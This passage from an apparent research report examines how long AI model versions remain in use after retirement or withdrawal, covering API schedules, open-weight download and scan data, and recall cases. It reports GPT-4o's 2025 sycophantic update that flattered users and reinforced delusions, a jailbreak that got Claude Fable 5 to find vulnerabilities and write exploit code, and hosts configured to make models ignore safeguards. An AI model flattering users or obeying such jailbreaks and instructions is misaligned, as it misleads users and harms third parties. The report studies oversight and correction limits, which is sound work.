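| Claude 3 Haiku | 7 March 2024 | 19 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 60 days | 25 months |
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days | 29 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 114 days | 12 months |
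| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 61 days | 12 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days | 15 months |

The four versions from 2023 and 2024 have an average service life of 29 months, compared with 14 months for the four from 2025. In the earlier latency example, that change would lower the worst-case bound from about 30% to about 20%. Part of the difference comes from which versions the table includes, because a 2025 version can have a retirement date by now only if its service life was fairly short. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, dates from October 2025 and is still active with no fixed retirement date. But service lives have probably shortened. Kim cites trackers that put them at 18 to 24 months in the past and 6 to 12 months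 now, a steeper fall than the table shows. Anthropic commits to about a year for its newest models, and will not retire Claude Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI's minimum is six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. OpenAI announced the shutdown of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o only three months ahead and gave no reason for the short notice in its list of shutdowns. In October 2026 a customer complained on the OpenAI Developer Forum that OpenAI had not given the required notice for this shutdown, which also covers GPT-4.1.

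Many customers stay on a version until it stops working. Kim estimates that 82% of moves off retired models came after the shutdown date, and the median move came 39 days after it. Longer notice seems to help, but the evidence is mixed. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% of moves were late. When OpenAI gave a year's notice before retiring its Assistants API, an interface for building AI assistants, only 13% were. But leaving that API required customers to rewrite their software, which may have made them plan ahead, and 97% of moves away from a preview of GPT-4 with vision were late despite 183 days' notice. Experience made little difference. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of moves were late both the first time and afterwards.

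These figures may exaggerate how many customers wait. Kim found the changes by searching for words such as "deprecated" and "model_not_found", which programmers are more likely to write after something has broken. Some of the software was not in active use, and reviewers classed only 40% of the genuine late moves as repairs to a working product. Large companies may also behave differently from the owners of public code. Still, the study suggests that many customers do not receive a fix available only in a newer model until the host switches off the old one.

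Programmers also tend to test forced moves poorly. In 93% of the changes, they replaced one model name with another, and only 11% of the changes added any check or evaluation. People who pinned a version because they distrusted untested behaviour may therefore adopt a new version in a hurry. With some programs, users can't see the failure. Kim found a dog breed identifier that answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model was no longer available.

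Retiring a model can also push customers towards models that nobody will retire. One participant in the *Deprecation notice* thread threatened to move to Mistral, Chinese or open-source models, which they expected to be more stable. Few customers seem to act on such threats, since only 8% of the moves in Kim's study were to another provider.

### Versions that outlast their retirement date

A partner's cloud can keep serving a version long after the developer retires it. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives 27 November 2026 as the end date for both Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet in AWS's Canadian region, seven months after Anthropic retired Haiku and 16 months after it retired Sonnet. Before removing such versions, AWS closes them to new customers, may cut off existing customers after 15 days without use, and warns that the model's provider may raise the price during the final months.

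Microsoft's retirement dates can be earlier or later than OpenAI's. In its June 2026 schedule, Microsoft planned to retire the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on 1 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's date, and GPT-5 on 6 February 2027, about two months after OpenAI's. Customers who fine-tuned that version of GPT-4o on Azure can run the result until 1 October 2027, a year after the original's planned retirement and more than three years after its release. On its own service, OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions when it shuts down the models they came from.

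Azure customers with reserved capacity have to switch to the replacement themselves. If they don't, they still lose the old version, because all requests to it fail from the retirement date and Microsoft grants no extensions. They can test the replacement in their own region for only about 30 days before that date. The switch takes 20 to 30 minutes, so almost all of the delay comes from testing and decision-making.

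Azure Government, the separate cloud for US public bodies, retires model versions on the same dates as the commercial cloud unless a replacement arrives late. In that case, Microsoft postpones the retirement so that customers have at least 30 days with both versions.

Private agreements can last longer than any of these arrangements. OpenAI's offer of dedicated capacity has no stated end date, and neither does the exception AWS makes for agreements with a model's provider.

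Anthropic still offers one retired model, Claude 3 Opus. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users of claude.ai can use it, and developers can request access through the API. Anthropic would like to keep every model available, but the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves, so it retires old versions mainly to free capacity for new ones. A retirement date is therefore a poor guide to whether a version has serious flaws, and a version with a known flaw may stay in service as long as any other.

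### Corrections that leave the weights alone

Anthropic can change the filters around a fixed version of Claude, and it sets them differently for different customers. For example, its Cyber Verification Program reduces the blocking classifiers for qualifying security professionals.

Hosts can also restrict who uses a version. Microsoft closes most models to new customers 12 months after launch, six months before it retires them. In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it available through the API. Such restrictions limit how many more decisions the old version will make, but they don't correct it for customers who keep their access.

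A host can retire a version early if it has a severe flaw. OpenAI's exception for safety and compliance allows this, and OpenAI promises as much notice as is reasonably possible. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a version in an emergency if it finds a security or compliance problem. Early retirement stops the version's errors on that service at once, whatever the customers do. But it would also break a great deal of software, because many projects fail to move within 60 days. A host therefore has good reason to tolerate moderate flaws until the scheduled retirement date.

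Filters work best on flaws that show in a single request or answer. Suppose a lender uses a model that rates applicants from one town slightly too low. The pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of answers, so a filter that screens one conversation at a time would miss it. The lender could adjust the scores or have staff review them, but the host could do little except offer another version.

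Because a host controls the systems around the weights, it can also introduce faults into a version that customers think of as unchanging. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the chatbot Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions that a host adds to each conversation. Hosts may also quietly serve a compressed copy of a model to save money.

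*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a test for safe encoding on the next. This might point to an unannounced change in the infrastructure, but the evidence is weak because the trial was small and a model's answers can vary between attempts without any such change.

Customers now have cheaper ways to check whether a pinned version has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests a single token at regular intervals and compares the probabilities the model assigned to it. The method can detect one step of fine-tuning and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods, but it requires probabilities that many hosts don't disclose. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents a method that uses only the model's output,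 and tests it on 131 services from 34 providers. Either method can alert a customer to a change, but the customer still has to find out whether it was a repair or a new fault.

### Which pinned versions are out of reach?

On a developer's own service, pinned versions are slow to correct only when filters can't catch the flaw. In that case, it is safest to assume that many customers will keep the version until its retirement date. Correction can take longer on a partner's cloud, which may still serve a version after the developer has retired it from its own service. It takes longer still on reserved and dedicated capacity where a contract has no public end date. In all these cases a host runs the machines and could stop the version in an emergency, though it may be unwilling to.

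Copies on classified military networks are different because Anthropic cannot correct them. Anthropic's own filing in the appeals court is evidence of this, but a finding in a parallel case is stronger. In August 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Department of Defense has deployed it. The government had earlier warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, but the government's record described no technical way to do so.

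The safeguards around the model are also outside Anthropic's control. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic's usage policy applies by contract, but the company has no technical way to enforce it and does not see how the department uses the model. If Anthropic discovered a flaw, it could warn the department and offer a new model, but it would need the department's help to add a filter, restrict access or retire the model earlier than planned.

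The department can still replace or remove these copies itself, though not necessarily quickly. In March 2026, after the dispute with Anthropic, the department's chief information officer told its components to remove the company's products within 180 days. To replace a flawed Claude model with a repaired one, the department would first have to test and approve the new model, and the old one could remain in use until then.

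## How widely are old open-weight models used, and for how long?

Nobody has a list of the people who run a publicly downloadable model. To work out how many decisions an old open-weight model still makes, a researcher would need to know how many copies are running and how many requests each one handles. No one collects these figures across all operators, so estimates rely on downloads, derivatives, internet scans and citations in scientific papers.

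Most of this evidence measures adoption rather than continued use. A company that installed Llama 2 in 2023 and has used it every day since may appear only once in the download records.

### What a download measures

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. They count any request to the servers that hold a model's files as a download, whether it comes from a person or a program. Programs make a large number of these requests. Software developers often set up tests that run automatically when somebody changes the code, and such a test may download a model only to check that it loads. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of five years of Hugging Face records, gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose tests automatically download OPT-125M, a small model that few people use. AI World, an AI statistics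 website, reports that some people also download a model repeatedly to raise its count.

Downloads can also greatly understate use. Lambert and Brand point out that a large deployment may count as one download if the operator keeps the files, and that cloud companies may store their own copies. Suppose a hospital downloads a model once and uses it to summarise 50,000 records a day. After a year, the model has produced about 18 million summaries from one download. A software project that downloads the same model for 50 tests a day adds about 18,000 downloads over the year, though none of the test outputs affect anyone.

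Download totals also depend heavily on the counting rule. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a model that turns text into numbers for uses such as search, received 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026. *Economies of Open Intelligence* used internal records that count at most one download per user, per model, per day. Under that rule, all 851,000 models in the study together had 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but much of the gap probably comes from programs that fetch the same files repeatedly.

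### Old models in the download records

Old models still rank high in raw downloads. The AI Wire reports that 13 of the 25 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face date from 2022 and none from 2026. Some of the 13 may be older, because Hugging Face did not record creation dates before 2022.

Lambert and Brand's figures cover only models that generate text. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are the most popular size, with about a third of the downloads tracked. On 23 May 2026, the ten most-downloaded models of that size were all more than a year old. Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, had the most downloads, at 152 million. A version of Mistral 7B from December 2023 had 59 million, and Llama 2 7B, from July 2023, had 31 million. These are totals since release, so older models have had more time to accumulate downloads, and the totals don't fall when people stop using a model.

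Changes in the totals are more informative. Downloads of all Llama models rose from 324 million to 476 million between September 2025 and March 2026, or about 25 million a month, although Meta released few new models in that period. But on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different hosted models, Llama's share of the text that open models processed fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter supplied figures only for each month's ten busiest open models, and by August no Llama model was among them.

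Customers of a service like OpenRouter can switch models by changing a name, which may be why Llama's share fell so fast there. Automated tests and private installations could keep downloading the old files for much longer. Lambert and Brand find that downloads generally follow the same trends as other evidence of use, but the two can diverge for an ageing model, as they did for Llama. Neither figure measures how many private copies are running.

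*Economies of Open Intelligence* excludes downloads of models more than a year old from its main analysis to deal with automatic downloads. It argues that better or more efficient versions usually exist by then, and that many downloads of older models come from outdated software that loads them without meaningful use. The filter makes sense for a study of current trends, but it cannot help to measure the use of old models because it is based on the assumption that such use hardly matters.

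The filter also lets some old models through, because it treats a new upload of old weights as a new model. Two uploads of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, together accounted for 3.5% of the downloads of models listed as created between August 2024 and August 2025.

Derivatives extend the life of old weights in a similar way, because a new derivative may be built on a model that is several years old. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in March 2026. *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, gave a count of more than 170,000 by the end of November, though the two counts may not use the same rules. Lambert and Brand found that 11% of the new derivatives in February 2026 were still based on Llama, ten months after Meta released Llama 4.

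Often someone other than the original developer distributes these files. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format that people use to run models on their own computers. Qwen's developer published only 54 of them. Someone who runs Qwen on a laptop may therefore have downloaded it from a third party, and the developer's own download figures would not include that copy.

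Most open models get little use. Hugging Face says that engagement with an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. The AI Wire reports that 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. The question of how long models stay in use therefore mainly concerns that small group.

### Can early downloads predict later use?

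Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, borrowed a formula that describes how scientific papers collect citations. They used it to describe the total number of fine-tuned derivatives, c, that a model has at age t:

c(t) = m(e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1).

Here μ sets how soon adoption peaks, σ sets how slowly it fades, and λ measures how attractive the model is overall. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as the model ages, and m is a scaling constant that Bhandari and colleagues set to 1. As t grows, the total approaches m(e^λ − 1). If λ is 10, the limit is about 22,000 derivatives.

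The formula fits most models reasonably well over the period observed. But it levels off whatever values its parameters take, so a good fit is not evidence that a model's total use has a limit.

Bhandari and colleagues also applied the formula to downloads. They used 20 days of data on DeepSeek-R1 to predict 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days of its release. Lambert and Brand counted 24.8 million after 16 months, having removed some suspicious spikes from their data. The prediction was about 50 times too high, so forecasts based on early popularity can greatly overestimate later use.

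### A scan for running copies

Internet scans come closer to measuring continued use, because they can find the same machine repeatedly. Many people run open-weight models with Ollama, a free program that normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on. Changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a 293-day search for these exposed machines by the security company SentinelOne and Censys, a company that scans the internet. They observed 175,108 machines, or hosts, in 130 countries a total of 7.23 million times.

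Most hosts appeared only briefly, and 36% appeared once. But about 23,000 hosts (13%) appeared more than 100 times each, with an average of about 240, and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. The contrast may be exaggerated, since a home computer whose internet address changes could look like several short-lived hosts. Among the persistent hosts, SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 highly capable ones that were available 87% of the time on average.

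Llama was the most common model family, followed by Qwen2 and then Gemma2, whether SentinelLABS counted observations, hosts or the days on which each host was present. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 and Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, so Gemma2 and Qwen2 both had successors for most of the scan. This suggests that many operators do not quickly replace a model when a newer one comes out.

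Evidence on how widely old open-weight models are used is limited, because family names don't reliably show a model's age. For example, Ollama files Qwen2.5 under Qwen2, and the Llama family includes several generations. A host may also list models that nobody uses. The average number of models per host rose from three in March to four by the last months of the year, which would happen if operators added new models without deleting old ones.

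More than 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model use other software to run code, read files or send requests. Such a model can act on a mistake as well as give a bad answer. The share of hosts where this could happen is probably smaller, because a host can advertise tool calling without having any tools connected. SentinelLABS also found at least 201 hosts with standard instructions for the model to ignore its safeguards.

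Nearly half of the hosts used the same compression method. SentinelLABS warns that a weakness in how these compressed models handle certain inputs could affect many hosts at once. That would be an example of the clustered failures discussed earlier.

The scan covers only publicly reachable machines running Ollama. It misses models behind company firewalls, on phones and in other programs, so the true number of running copies is presumably much larger. Exposed hosts may also be unusual, because a careful organisation would not normally leave a model open to everyone. SentinelLABS often couldn't tell who was responsible for the hosts it found, and it couldn't classify the network for 16% to 19% of them, depending on the method.

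The scan also does not count requests. In the earlier example of a model whose use levels off, the remaining copies made 1 million decisions a day. The 23,000 persistent hosts would together reach that total if each answered about 44 requests a day across all the models it runs. One heavy chatbot user could send that many, but some of the hosts may answer almost none.

### How long scientists keep using a model

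The most detailed evidence of decline comes from *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026). It covers 62 language models released between 2019 and 2023, nearly all of them open, and 108,514 papers that cite them. Because many papers cite a model only as background, Trišović used a language model to classify, from the sentences around each citation, whether the researchers had used the cited model in their work. It classed 22,504 papers as adopters.

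Trišović defines a model's time to peak as its age in the year when the most papers adopt it. Its lifespan is the length of the unbroken period around that peak in which yearly adoption stays at or above half its peak level. Suppose 20 papers adopt a model in its first year, followed by 60, 100, 70 and 30 in the next four years. Adoption peaks in the third year, and the lifespan runs from roughly the second year to the fourth. Thirty papers still adopt the model in the fifth year, after its lifespan has ended.

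To reduce the effect of random year-to-year variation, she fitted a parabola to each model's yearly figures and calculated time to peak and lifespan from the curve. With each later release year, time to peak was 27% shorter and lifespan was 23% shorter. If the decline in lifespan holds at that rate over four years, a model from 2023 has about 35% of the lifespan of a model from 2019. Release year predicted lifespan much better than a model's size or design did.

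| Release year | Models | Years of data | Age at peak adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13 | 7 | 4.0 years |
| 2020 | 6 | 6 | 3.4 years |
| 2021 | 6 | 5 | 2.9 years |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 | 2.0 years |
| 2023 | 19 | 3 | 1.5 years |

The newest models in the table have the earliest peaks, but they also have the fewest years of data. By the end of 2025, nobody could have observed a 2023 model peaking at the age of four. Statisticians call this problem right-censoring, because the study ends before some models have peaked. Trišović leaves out models whose adoption was still rising, because their peak is unknown. This excludes the longest-lasting cases, so the estimated lifespans are too short, and Trišović describes them as lower bounds.

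Censoring could also exaggerate the trend, since it affects recent models most. To check this, Trišović kept only models with at least four years of data, and the yearly reduction in time to peak fell from 27% to 18%. She argues that it would have disappeared if censoring had produced the whole effect. The direction of the trend therefore seems fairly secure, but its size is less certain. The 2023 result is the weakest because a parabola can pass exactly through any three yearly points, so its fit is little evidence that the curve has the right shape.

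The study also included only models with at least three years of observed adoption, which had the opposite effect. This excluded models that researchers quickly abandoned, so the lifespans describe fairly successful models.

### Why papers are a poor guide to decisions

A paper counts once whether it reports ten requests to a model or ten million. It also appears months after the work, and the researchers may never use the model again. Scientists often have a reason to choose a recent model, because they want to compare their methods with the best available. A business that uses a model to sort invoices may have no such reason, and if its old model works, the business may keep using it for years without publishing anything.

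Trišović notes that even scientists may stop citing a model once it becomes a standard part of their software. This would make the use of older models appear to decline faster than it does.

She also measures each model against its own peak, so a shorter lifespan does not necessarily mean fewer decisions. If a new model stays popular for half as long as an old one but handles ten times as many requests a day, it makes about five times as many decisions while it is popular. The study has no data on requests, so it cannot show whether newer models handle more of them.

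Some old models have lasted well. In 2025, six years after OpenAI released GPT-2, its adoption in papers was still at 78% of its peak. RoBERTa Large, also from 2019, was at 79%. GPT-2 has already been in use longer than any pinned version in the earlier table of service lives, where the longest was 40 months. Popular open-weight models can therefore stay in use for at least six years, though few are likely to stay as close to their peak adoption as these two.

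### Is the number of decisions effectively unbounded?

Trišović's results and the Ollama scan are compatible. She counts a model's lifespan as over when adoption falls below half its peak, while the scan shows a large group of hosts that stay online. A model could lose 90% of its users and still run on thousands of machines. The two studies make it likely that use of most models declines, but that popular ones keep a group of operators whom nobody can list.

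Neither study shows what eventually happens to this group. A parabola eventually falls to zero, so Trišović's method cannot distinguish a model that disappears from one whose use levels off at 5% of its peak. The scan lasted less than ten months, and its results don't show how long each host kept a particular version. Whether the total number of errors has a limit depends on which of these happens, as the earlier calculation for declining use showed.

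"Effectively unbounded" is therefore too strong if it means that an old model will go on making decisions forever. Computers break, new software drops support for old file formats, and operators lose interest. Most models never become popular. If only a few dozen people download a model, it is reasonable to guess that it will make few decisions in total, although a single operator could use it heavily enough to make that guess wrong.

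The phrase is easier to defend as a statement about what a developer can know. Before releasing a model, a developer cannot give an upper limit for the number of decisions its copies will make, and cannot count them afterwards. Any safety argument that multiplies an error rate by the total number of decisions therefore lacks the second figure. The developer can try several assumed totals, but the 50-fold error in the forecast for DeepSeek-R1 suggests that the range would have to be very wide.

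Repeated scans that record exact versions could narrow that range. If the same hosts replaced old versions within a year or two, prolonged use of old models would look less likely, at least on exposed machines. The scans would still miss private networks, where an operator can keep an old model running without outsiders knowing.

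## What happened when developers tried to withdraw a model?

The developer of an open-weight model can delete the official files, but nobody can count the copies. A company that hosts its own model can switch it off for everyone. The table compares seven withdrawals. The third column gives the time from the model's release to the first action against it.

| Model | Problem | Time to first action | What the developer did | What people could still use |
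|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Excessive flattery and agreement | 3 days | Changed the system prompt, then restored the previous version | The previous version |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2025–26 | OpenAI had a newer model | 15 months | Removed it, brought it back, then removed it again | Newer models, and GPT-4o through the API |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A jailbreak, followed by a government order | 3 days | Suspended both, added a classifier, restored access | Other Claude models |
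| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | A missed toxicity test | Hours | Deleted the files | Copies on GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, August 2024 | Abuse images in the training data, though this was not the stated reason | Nearly 2 years | Deleted the official page | Re-uploads and derivatives |
| VibeVoice, September 2025 | Uses that Microsoft had not intended | 10 days | Removed the speech code and the larger model | The smaller model, and copies of the larger one |
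| Mage-Flow, July 2026 | Unknown | About a week | Removed the files | Re-uploads and compressed versions |

These cases drew attention or left public traces, so they can't show how often withdrawals fail. A model that its developer deleted before anyone copied it would probably leave no trace.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began to roll out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from user feedback and internal monitoring. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

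Some users therefore had the faulty version for about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them sent ten messages a week and GPT-4o answered them all, the update produced nearly 3 billion answers in the four days between the full rollout and the end of the rollback. So k can be very large even when the correction is fast, and the rollback did nothing about advice people had already received.

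OpenAI could act this quickly partly because it still had a better-behaved version and controlled which version ran, so it didn't have to understand the flaw first. In an early assessment after the withdrawal, OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together encouraged sycophancy. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

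OpenAI's checks before release had not stopped the update. The results of its automated tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. It has since promised to add such tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch.

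OpenAI also concluded that its tests would never catch everything, and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems. Relying on real-world use to find small flaws is reasonable if a company can undo a release within a day, but not if users already have their own copies.

### Why GPT-4o came back

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and tried to move ChatGPT users off GPT-4o. Many objected, and some organised a campaign under the hashtag #Keep4o. VentureBeat reported that they valued the old model's tone, consistency and emotional responsiveness. Some people had used it as a main source of comfort or as a romantic partner. Its removal also disrupted other users' work.

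OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. It later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas, and that they preferred the old model's warmth.

An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon attributed the campaign to the model's flaws. In November 2025 he called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and argued that its training had made it prone to flatter people and reinforce their delusions. On this view, the behaviour that harms users also makes them want to keep the model, so a developer may meet the most resistance when it withdraws a model with this kind of flaw.

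The April episode partly supports Roon's argument, because users in OpenAI's trial had liked the more sycophantic version. But OpenAI had removed that version before the campaign. Some campaigners also had ordinary reasons to object, like the customers who pin a version because their software works with it. The protest alone can't show how many campaigners the model had harmed.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after its first attempt. It gave 15 days' notice, and dated versions stayed available through the API. By then 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Even with the 500 million users ChatGPT had in April 2025, that would be 500,000 people. The share was presumably higher among subscribers, since OpenAI had restored the model for them.

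Before finally retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI used feedback about it to give GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and more settings for warmth and enthusiasm. This probably made the old model easier to give up. But if users are attached to the behaviour that a developer wants to correct by replacing a model, the developer has a commercial reason to keep some of that behaviour in the replacement.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

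Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those on its own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order did not give details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

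The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could also write the demonstration code.

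Anthropic had a strong interest in this result because it wanted to sell its products again. If the result is right, attackers lost little from the suspension, because the other models stayed available. Withdrawing a hosted model can end all use of it without making its abilities any harder to obtain.

Anthropic corrected the problem with a new safety classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, after a 19-day break, and Anthropic said access through partners' clouds would follow as soon as possible.

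Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has similar weaknesses, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. It has begun to draft a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the current proposal, severity depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily people can find it.

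Such a scale could help the host of a model decide whether a flaw calls for an extra filter or a full suspension.

The suspension also worried many businesses that had not started using Fable 5. In *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026), Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty and is chief technology officer of Accenture, said that almost nobody had taken seriously the idea that the United States could cut off access to these systems. Warner also saw no ready alternative.

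The practical damage was probably smaller than it would have been with a version that customers had pinned for a year, because they had only had three days to build on Fable 5 and Anthropic's other models kept working.

Some customers may respond by relying less on US providers, though a survey by the cloud platform CUDO Compute found that 43% of organisations still put cost and performance ahead of such concerns. A company that runs open weights on its own machines would avoid such suspensions but also miss corrections like Anthropic's new classifier.

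### Deleted models that stayed online

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a language model, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a test that Microsoft required before release. The test was for toxicity, or how readily a model produces abusive or hateful text. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face.

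WizardLM-2's developers apologised on X and promised to run the missed toxicity test and then release the model again, according to Teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*. Missing the test was not evidence that the model was unusually toxic.

Microsoft had more time to observe VibeVoice, a model that turns text into up to 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers. It released the model on 25 August 2025 and withdrew it by 4 September. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) says the company had discovered uses "inconsistent with the stated intent", but does not describe them. It also warns that people could use realistic synthetic speech for impersonation and fraud, which may have been the concern.

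In its original notice, Microsoft said it had disabled the project until it was confident that such use was "no longer possible". It could not have met that condition for copies on other people's machines. In its current notice, Microsoft omits the condition and says only that it removed the text-to-speech code.

By 4 September, other developers had made a backup of VibeVoice that included the code. Their page, also called *VibeVoice* (2025), announced on 6 September, within days of the withdrawal, that unofficial tools for fine-tuning the model were coming soon.

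The withdrawal was also partial. Microsoft's page still links to the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter version. A copied description, *VibeVoice 1.5B*, lists the larger version as disabled, but that version is still available elsewhere. *VibeVoice-Large* is a copy of another user's re-upload, so deleting that re-upload alone would not have removed the model from Hugging Face.

Microsoft's *Mage* dates the release of Mage-Flow, an image generator, to 22 July 2026 and describes the model as suitable for research only. M-vdBerg, a Hugging Face user with no connection to Microsoft, reports in *Mage-Flow* that the company removed the model around the end of July, and offers a copy saved beforehand. The reason for the removal is unclear because M-vdBerg gives none, so the case is evidence of how copies survive, but not that a safety recall failed.

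Microsoft had released Mage-Flow under the MIT licence, which lets people redistribute it. The documentation for ComfyUI, an image-generation program, directs users to repackaged versions of the model, including compressed ones for different hardware. Someone who follows those instructions may never learn that Microsoft withdrew the original.

Users of an unofficial copy also have trouble checking what they have downloaded. M-vdBerg says the files are unchanged and supplies checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents. With these, users can confirm that their download matches M-vdBerg's upload, but not that the upload matches Microsoft's files. The space for naming the exact Microsoft revision still contains a placeholder. M-vdBerg also offers no safety review or support, so people who rely on the copy may be less likely to hear about a flaw or receive a fix.

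The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its official page on Hugging Face in August 2024, nearly two years after the model became public. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University had reported images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the public dataset used to train the model. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of old research models, so the finding may not have been the reason.

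By then, people had built many derivatives of the model, and deleting the official page did not affect them. Removing the images from the dataset would not have changed weights already trained on them. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

### What a takedown can achieve

A takedown makes a model harder to find and use. Programs that download it by its official name stop working unless someone changes the name or has already downloaded the files. To use M-vdBerg's copy of Mage-Flow, for example, a programmer has to replace Microsoft's name with M-vdBerg's in the code. That takes a few seconds for someone who knows about the copy, but a casual user who finds the official page missing may pick another model.

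Casper and colleagues agree that ending official distribution can make a model much less accessible, but there is little evidence on how many users a takedown deters. *Mage-Flow*, another re-upload of Microsoft's model, had only seven downloads in a month, but other copies may have had far more.

A popular model can still have many users after its official page disappears. The two popular uploads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 mentioned earlier date from August 2024 or later, so people who wanted the model evidently had little trouble finding it.

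Suppose 10,000 people would eventually have run a model, but the developer deletes it after 100 of them have downloaded it. Another 900 later get it from re-uploads. The takedown has then prevented 90% of the expected use, even though it removed none of the copies already downloaded. If the model's errors are small and everyone would have used it equally, the takedown has also prevented about 90% of the harm.

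Deliberate misuse may fall by much less. Suppose 50 of the original 10,000 people wanted the model for fraud. They would have more reason than most to search for a copy, so all 50 might be among the 1,000 who still get one. The takedown would then have prevented none of the fraud, and the share of users who commit it would have risen from 0.5% to 5%. If a single user could cause a disaster with the model, deterring casual users would hardly reduce the risk.

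Delay makes a takedown less effective, even against small errors. Interest in most open models fades within weeks, so a developer has to delete a model within hours or days to prevent most of its expected use. After ten days, as with VibeVoice, many of the people who want the model may already have it. After two years, a takedown mainly affects new users and programs that download the files again each time they run.

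## Why do new failures appear in a model that does not change?

Taking a model down does not change existing copies, but their operators may still run into failures that nobody saw in the model's first months. Heavier use exposes rare failures that tests missed, correct answers become wrong as the world changes, and people discover weaknesses and share them.

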